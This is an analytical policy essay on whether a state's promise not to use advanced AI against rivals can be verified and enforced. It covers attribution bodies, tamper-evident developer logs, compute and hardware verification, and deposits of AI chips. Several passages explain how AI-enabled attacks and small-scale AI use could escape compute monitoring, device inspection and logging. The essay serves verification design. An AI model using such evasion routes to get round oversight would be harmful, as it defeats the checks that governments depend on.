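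In Patell and Guest's formal model, the promise works only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from using its advantage. Otherwise, such a government can make the promise, wait until its AI is strong enough and then break it. Spending heavily at the start to demonstrate good faith does not solve the problem, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the money to prevent its rivals from attacking in the meantime.

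In the model, the government always suffers a loss if it breaks its promise, which is a reasonable assumption if it openly conquers a rival. Covert breaches make the condition harder to meet. If the chance of proving a breach is 0.15, the loss would again have to be 6.7 times the gain, which here might be control over another country.

Patell and Guest reply that partial reassurance may be enough. A rival is unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, and that the United States would use it against the rival. Suppose the rival thinks each of these has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it. The danger is then 12.5 per cent. If the rival would start a war to prevent a danger above 10 per cent, a promise that lowered only the last probability to 35 per cent would reduce the danger to about 8.8 per cent and prevent the war. The promise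 may not have to last forever either, because the rival might expect to catch up.

This is a good answer to the problem of how to avoid a preventive war. War with a nuclear power is so dangerous that a little reassurance could well be enough to dissuade a state from starting one. The argument is less convincing for a non-use assurance, because persuading a state not to attack is easier than persuading it to give up its own AI and depend on the promise for years.

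Concern for reputation probably deters minor breaches better than decisive ones, which a state exercising restraint has most reason to fear. A government might decide that stealing a ministry's email was not worth a scandal, but it would be less likely to give up a chance to dominate a rival to avoid one.

The assuring state has its own reasons to want a stronger penalty. Aarne and Petrie expect that leading states would vastly prefer to promise not to threaten others' sovereignty, if they could make the promise credible. A state that wants to keep most of the benefits of its lead might therefore agree to a costly penalty, such as losing a deposit if it breaks the promise.

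### Proof without a penalty

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection would deter a state from cheating only if it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures that restored the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military measures that went further.

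Iklé made this argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) summarises in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. He expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought that restoring the earlier situation was a poor deterrent, because a violator would come out ahead if it escaped detection and, if caught, would be no worse off than if there had been no agreement. He described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured state had to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a more dangerous military competition.

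A state that has paused AI development could at best restore the earlier situation by resuming it, and after a long pause it could not do even that. By Iklé's reasoning, a state that can threaten only to resume development has almost no deterrent.

Roberts found in 2001 that governments had built many more institutions for dealing with treaty violations since Iklé wrote, but had rarely made a violator comply again unless its regime changed. States also took little interest in violations that did not threaten them. For example, Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's weapons. Roberts adds that some allies must have found it easier to argue with Washington about the evidence than to help punish a violator.

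Later events supported Roberts on North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq, however, showed that a penalty without proof can be disastrous for everyone involved. After the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Iraq had violated its obligations earlier, but it suffered the heaviest penalty partly for weapons it no longer had.

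The closest historical parallel to a non-use assurance is probably the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. In 2014, soldiers without insignia took control of Ukraine's Crimean peninsula. Russia initially denied involvement, as Baliga and colleagues note, but it annexed Crimea in March, and in April President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian troops had been there.

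By then nobody needed a forensic investigation to establish what Russia had done. The UN General Assembly voted by 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to support Ukraine's territorial integrity. Putin still disputed that the promise applied, suggesting that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. The memorandum specified no penalty and did not oblige the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine, but they and their allies imposed sanctions and excluded Russia from the G8 group of large economies.

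In the first inequality, q was close to 1, but Russia's leaders evidently thought P was smaller than G. The penalties may have discouraged Russia from going further in 2014, but they did not make it leave Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. Proof helped Ukraine win diplomatic support, but it would have helped much more if other states had already committed to a serious response.

### What an unprovable promise can still do

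A promise can also affect officials in the government that made it, without anyone having to prove a breach to a foreign court. A lawyer can object that a proposed operation would break the promise, and a cautious planner may never propose such an operation. Patell and Guest think written rules on how a government uses AI would add small but real obstacles to misuse. They also regard repeated diplomatic statements as unreliable but useful evidence of a government's intentions.

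These internal checks can fail, because a promise guides officials only if they know about it and have some power to act on it. American law normally requires the president to tell Congress's intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but Patell and Guest point out that the law's exceptions could leave most members uninformed indefinitely. In the Philippine vaccine campaign, the military overrode the diplomats who objected.

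Officials who cannot stop an operation may leak it. A public promise gives them a stronger reason to do so and helps outsiders see why the leak matters. A leaked order could also show who authorised the operation and which AI system they used, the facts investigators find hardest to prove.

Suppose 50 people know about a breach, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If the promise raised each person's chance to 2 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 64 per cent. If AI agents did most of the work, perhaps only five people would need to know, and the same change would raise the overall chance only from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent. The promise would still help, but it would add less to the chance of exposure because there would be far fewer people for it to influence.

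A promise also changes what other governments expect. If the United States had promised not to carry out the hacking that China accuses the NSA of, China could have accused it of breaking its word, rather than just of doing what many states do. Other governments might still have stayed silent, but with less excuse, and those considering a similar promise from Washington would have had reason to pay attention.

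These effects are probably modest, but they can still be worth having when the possible harm is large. With the earlier figures, a promise that lowered the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, just by making officials more hesitant, would be worth $4 billion over a decade. The restraining state would lose that benefit if it trusted the promise enough to neglect its defences and the chance rose back to 10 per cent.

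## Terms and institutions that would make a breach easier to prove

A state that gives a non-use assurance could also accept terms that make a breach easier to prove. Some would help the restraining state notice an attack, and others would help investigators trace it or show that the attacker used AI. A few would impose consequences for a breach even without full proof. Most of these terms would require one side to reveal information it has good reasons to hide.

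### Help with noticing an attack

The assuring state or an ally could give the restraining state sensors that record traffic on its networks, AI models that search those records for intruders, and training for its investigators. The United States already offers something similar in its "hunt forward" operations, in which military teams look for intruders on the networks of governments that invite them. One team went to Albania after the Iranian cyberattack in 2022.

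This kind of aid mainly improves detection, but it can also help with tracing. For example, paying to store network records for two years would be useful because many organisations keep them for only 90 days.

The danger is that the assuring state gains access to the networks it helps protect. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world, and read many of the buyers' messages. Journalists revealed the full story only in 2020. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) warns that a state that sends AI chips to another might have secretly modified them. A defensive model could be worse, because its developer might train it to overlook the assuring state's tools. The restraining state would have few people able to discover this, because it would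 have given up advanced AI development.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a safeguard for verification hardware that might also suit sensors. Two rival blocs would each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A restraining state could put a sensor from the assuring state beside one from the assuring state's rival and compare what they recorded. The suppliers would then have to collude to hide an intrusion, although each could still spy on its own unless local staff stopped the sensors from sending data abroad. The restraining state could analyze the data with open-weight models on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, even if they were weaker than the best hosted models.

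### An independent body to name the attacker

Other governments will see the restraining state's evidence as an accuser's evidence, however good it is. A finding from an independent body would carry more weight. The closest precedent for such a body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. According to the OPCW, two teams divide the work in Syria. One determines whether someone used toxic chemicals as weapons, and the other, the Investigation and Identification Team, looks for the perpetrators.

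Until 2018 the OPCW's own investigators could not say who was responsible for a chemical attack. A joint OPCW-United Nations body had that power, and in 2017 it blamed Syrian government forces for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the joint body's mandate in the Security Council (Al-Bab, 2018). Britain and other governments took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto, and members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign responsibility (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

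In its first report, in April 2020, the team found Syria's air force responsible for sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017 (Masterson 2020, *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*). In later reports, it blamed the air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita. In a 2024 report, it blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack, which is some evidence that the team had not decided in advance to blame Syria's government. The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well short of certainty. For Kafr Zeita, it interviewed dozens of witnesses, analysed samples and reviewed satellite images, according to Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*.

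Russia and a few other countries opposed the OPCW team and then tried to delay it, according to Al-Bab's *Political pressures expected as new team starts investigating chemical attacks in Syria* (2019). Dawn's *New chemical weapons team starts work to find Syria culprits* reports that Syria refused access to the team's chief, and that Russia and Syria both called the OPCW "politicised". When the team reported that Syria had used chemical weapons in Saraqib, Syria dismissed the charge as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, judged that the team was a step in the right direction but also had drawbacks.

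Western states' role in pushing the new power through does not make the findings wrong. The more serious weakness was delay. The team did not report on the October 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita until January 2026. By then President Bashar al-Assad had fallen, and Syria cooperated with the team for the first time, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026). Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026) reports that, in October 2026, the state news agency said the new government had handed over about 100,000 documents on the old chemical programme. The penalty was also light. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

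A similar body for AI attacks would mainly improve attribution. It would need a rule preventing the assuring state and its allies from blocking an investigation. It would also have a harder job than the chemical investigators, who had victims in hospital and a gas cylinder on the ground. Syria's rebels had no air force, so showing that a helicopter dropped the cylinder nearly identified the state responsible. A rented server is much weaker evidence of who sent an AI agent.

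*Stateless Attribution* (2017), by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments. Technical experts from universities and companies would work with specialists in law and policy to investigate major cyberattacks, and the consortium would publish its findings for others to check.

Without government members, the consortium would be harder to dismiss as a tool of one bloc. But it would lack the intercepts and informants that most often show who gave an order, so it would be good at explaining how an attack worked but would struggle to link it to a state. Critics could also question its independence, since many of the best investigators work for American companies, one of which, Microsoft, commissioned RAND's study. As a compromise, governments could show the consortium intelligence in private,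 provided that the consortium said how far its conclusion depended on that material.

### Logs, deadlines and a neutral examiner

An attribution body could still fail to prove the last element, that a covered AI system was used, because the best evidence would be in a developer's activity logs. The assuring state could require its developers to keep those logs, to notify any state whose networks their AI systems had broken into, and to let a neutral examiner see the relevant records.

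Storing usage data is cheap compared with processing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing a byte of usage data for a month costs about $3.75 × 10⁻¹², while processing it with a large model costs about $1.96 × 10⁻⁸. A month's storage therefore adds around 0.02 per cent to the processing cost, and two years' storage would add a little under half a per cent at the same prices.

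Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the logs would include patients' records, company secrets and other governments' business. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for a short time, perhaps days, or letting large customers store their own. Short retention would not work well because an intruder may stay far longer than that, and customer storage would not work well because a customer who is attacking another country will not keep honest records of it. Encrypted storage under the developer's control is probably the best compromise.

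The examiner would also need to know that nobody had altered the logs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines laboratories and cloud companies producing tamper-evident records for a jointly governed secretariat. The developer could, for example, calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each day's log and send the secretariat only the hash, which would not reveal the log's contents. If someone later changed a line, the log would no longer match its hash.

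Replaying the log could partly test whether it was accurate when the developer made it, which a hash cannot show. An AI model often gives different answers to the same request, because its software chooses words partly at random and its chips may round numbers in a different order each time. Baker and colleagues explain how to remove this variation by fixing the random choices, processing requests in the same groups and using consistent arithmetic. An examiner could then rerun a sample of requests on the model named in the log and check that the answers matched those recorded. This would expose an invented answer or a substituted model, but not a request the developer left out.

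To protect secrets, the examiner could work on computers that both states had inspected, ask narrow questions, and disclose only a yes or no to each. In the hypothetical blackout, for example, one question might be whether any user's agent had contacted the engineer's workstation in the week before the breakers opened.

There is a good precedent for notification. After the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed in 1986 that a country with a serious nuclear accident must promptly notify any others it might affect. An AI agreement could set a deadline of, say, 72 hours. It would also need to require developers to search for incidents, because otherwise they could avoid reporting anything by not looking. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach and four more to report it.

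The 1986 convention also has a gap, because it lets states choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. An assuring state would probably demand the same freedom for its armed forces' AI, which would be the most likely source of a deliberate breach.

### Making a state answer for its systems

The assuring state could agree to accept responsibility for any attack that investigators traced to an AI system under its jurisdiction, whoever had ordered it. The restraining state would no longer have to prove that the attackers acted for the assuring state. If investigators were 80 per cent sure of each of the four elements, dropping this one would raise their confidence in the whole case from 41 to 51 per cent. The assuring state would also have a reason to police its own companies.

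A 1972 convention on space law similarly makes a state liable for any damage on the ground caused by an object it launches, and the victim does not have to prove fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million.

But people routinely use other countries' AI models, whereas nobody can secretly borrow another country's satellite. Under such a rule, the United States would have had to answer for the Claude Code campaign, even though China was the suspected culprit. A third state could wreck the agreement by using a stolen access key to attack with the assuring state's AI, and would no longer need to forge evidence linking the attack to that state's government.

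A milder rule would avoid the worst of this by requiring the assuring state to compensate the victim and open the relevant logs within a fixed time, with the full penalty only if it refused. Baker and colleagues make a related suggestion for deciding whether a government is behind a company's violation. A host government can be expected to notice and report violations on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. This inference needs some caution, because a government would often know less about an intrusion than the company whose agents carried it out.

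### Checks on computing

All of these duties apply only to systems that somebody admits to running. To find out about others, states could check how each other's AI chips are used. Baker and colleagues divide this job into checking that the declared uses are what the operator says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

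- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips run;
- taps on the connections between chips, which could copy the traffic for comparison with the declared work;
- power meters and other sensors, which could estimate how much computing a data centre did, while a trusted computer reran samples of the declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
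- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues designed these checks for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, such as training a leading model. An attack may need far less computing power, as no more than eight agents at a time worked on the Taiwan breach. If inspectors could measure the total computing of a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips to within 1 per cent, its operator could hide the work of 1,000 chips inside the margin of error, which would probably be enough for a serious campaign.

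The layers that depend on people have a similar weakness. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, any of whom might have revealed the project if it had been forbidden. But a handful of officers could use a finished model to run an attack, which leaves fewer people who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think only the chip features and network taps might catch small-scale use, because these can observe everything a chip does. Both still need substantial development before they could resist a determined state.

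Measuring how much computing was done would not show what it was for. A company testing a client's defences and a military unit attacking a foreign ministry might use the same model, the same number of chips and nearly the same commands. The main difference is whether the target's owner agreed to the intrusion.

Hardware could also prevent a breach. Aarne and Petrie describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a tamper-resistant device attached to each AI chip could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. They suggest these devices might one day confirm that a military AI system would refuse to take part in offensive actions, but they call this one of their most speculative ideas. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

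Even mature devices would leave room for a small cheat. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart about one new device in every thousand. If a saboteur had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If the saboteur had compromised only one device, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Yet one device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. The thief could then run it on unregistered chips, which Aarne and Petrie expect to remain available in small numbers.

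Proving that no hidden system exists is harder still. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that it has no secret team elsewhere. Counting chips narrows the possibilities, because a chip that inspectors find in a declared data centre cannot also be in a hidden one. But there are many chips to count. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that the American company Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of two million chips, 20,000 would still be missing, and the count would leave out any that the state had made in secret.

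Syria's chemical weapons show how long a state can keep a stockpile secret, and a copy of an AI model would be much easier to hide than a bomb. Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 and agreed to declare and hand over everything it had. In May 2026, well after the old government had fallen, the OPCW reported finding dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

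How much doubt to tolerate is partly a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

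Daley expects a vicious circle with AI inspections. They reveal secrets, so the inspected state restricts access, which leaves more doubt and leads the other side to demand more intrusive inspections. Better AI tools could make this worse, because inspectors could infer more from the same data than either side intended. A restraining state would also have little to offer in return, since it would have no advanced AI programme of its own to open to inspection.

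Checks on computing therefore work well for verifying limits on large training projects but poorly for verifying a non-use assurance. Harack and colleagues reach a similar judgment about their own, wider set of proposals. They think five years of serious effort could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable, but the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be limited.

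### Acting on suspicion

If full proof is often unavailable, the agreement could specify what happens without it. The mildest term is a duty to consult, under which the restraining state could ask about a suspicious incident without making an accusation, and the assuring state would have to answer by a set date. Baker and colleagues describe further steps for cases that remain unclear: an investigation of particular sites or people, more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, a temporary shutdown of some computers, and finally a partial penalty.

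The United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms agreements, and it quietly settled some ambiguities. It did much less when one side was determined to deny a violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The radar stayed in place throughout the dispute, but evidence of an AI attack might not last that long. Consultation over such an attack would therefore need short deadlines, with each unanswered question leading automatically to the next step.

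Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. They see three difficulties. A state that gets its deposit back after ten years could wait and then attack. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. And a state powerful enough to conquer a rival might also be able to take its deposit back by force.

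Patell and Guest's most interesting answer to the first difficulty is to use AI chips as the deposit. The assuring state would keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely without sitting idle. If the state broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. To deal with theft, they suggest that the host destroy the chips as soon as it notices an attack. This works less well against a covert breach, which the host might not hear about for months. A neutral panel would have to decide whether there had been a breach, and the assuring state could move its most important work elsewhere in the meantime.

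A similar arrangement has existed for financial claims. When Iran released its American hostages in 1981, the two countries set up a tribunal in The Hague with three Iranian members, three American members and three from other countries. It paid successful American claimants from a billion dollars of Iranian money held in a special account. Iran also promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in the 1990s, so the money already in the account was a much better guarantee than the promise to add more.

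The panel would need a standard of proof, and with a lower one it would punish more innocent states. Suppose, with invented figures, that it hears 100 cases, of which 20 involve a real breach, and scores the evidence in each. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with an average of 0 for innocent states and 1.5 for guilty ones. The panel orders forfeiture when the score is above a chosen threshold.

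| Threshold | Guilty states punished, out of 20 | Innocent states punished, out of 80 | Share of punishments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 5 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 25 | 59% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 would catch about seven more guilty states and punish about 19 more innocent ones. An assuring state that expected this would be unlikely to sign.

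A larger deposit with a stricter standard would be fairer to innocent states. At a threshold of 1.5, a guilty state that came before the panel would lose half of its deposit on average, and an innocent one would lose 6.7 per cent. If the panel raised the threshold to 2.5 and the deposit were slightly more than three times as large, a guilty state would face the same average loss, but an innocent state's would fall to about 2 per cent of the original deposit. But Patell and Guest think a powerful state is very unlikely to hand over so much at present.

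The agreement should also bar the restraining state from receiving any of the forfeited deposit beyond compensation for damage that the panel has confirmed. If that state stood to receive 50,000 advanced AI chips from its accusation, neutral governments would have good reason to wonder whether it had caused the blackout itself.
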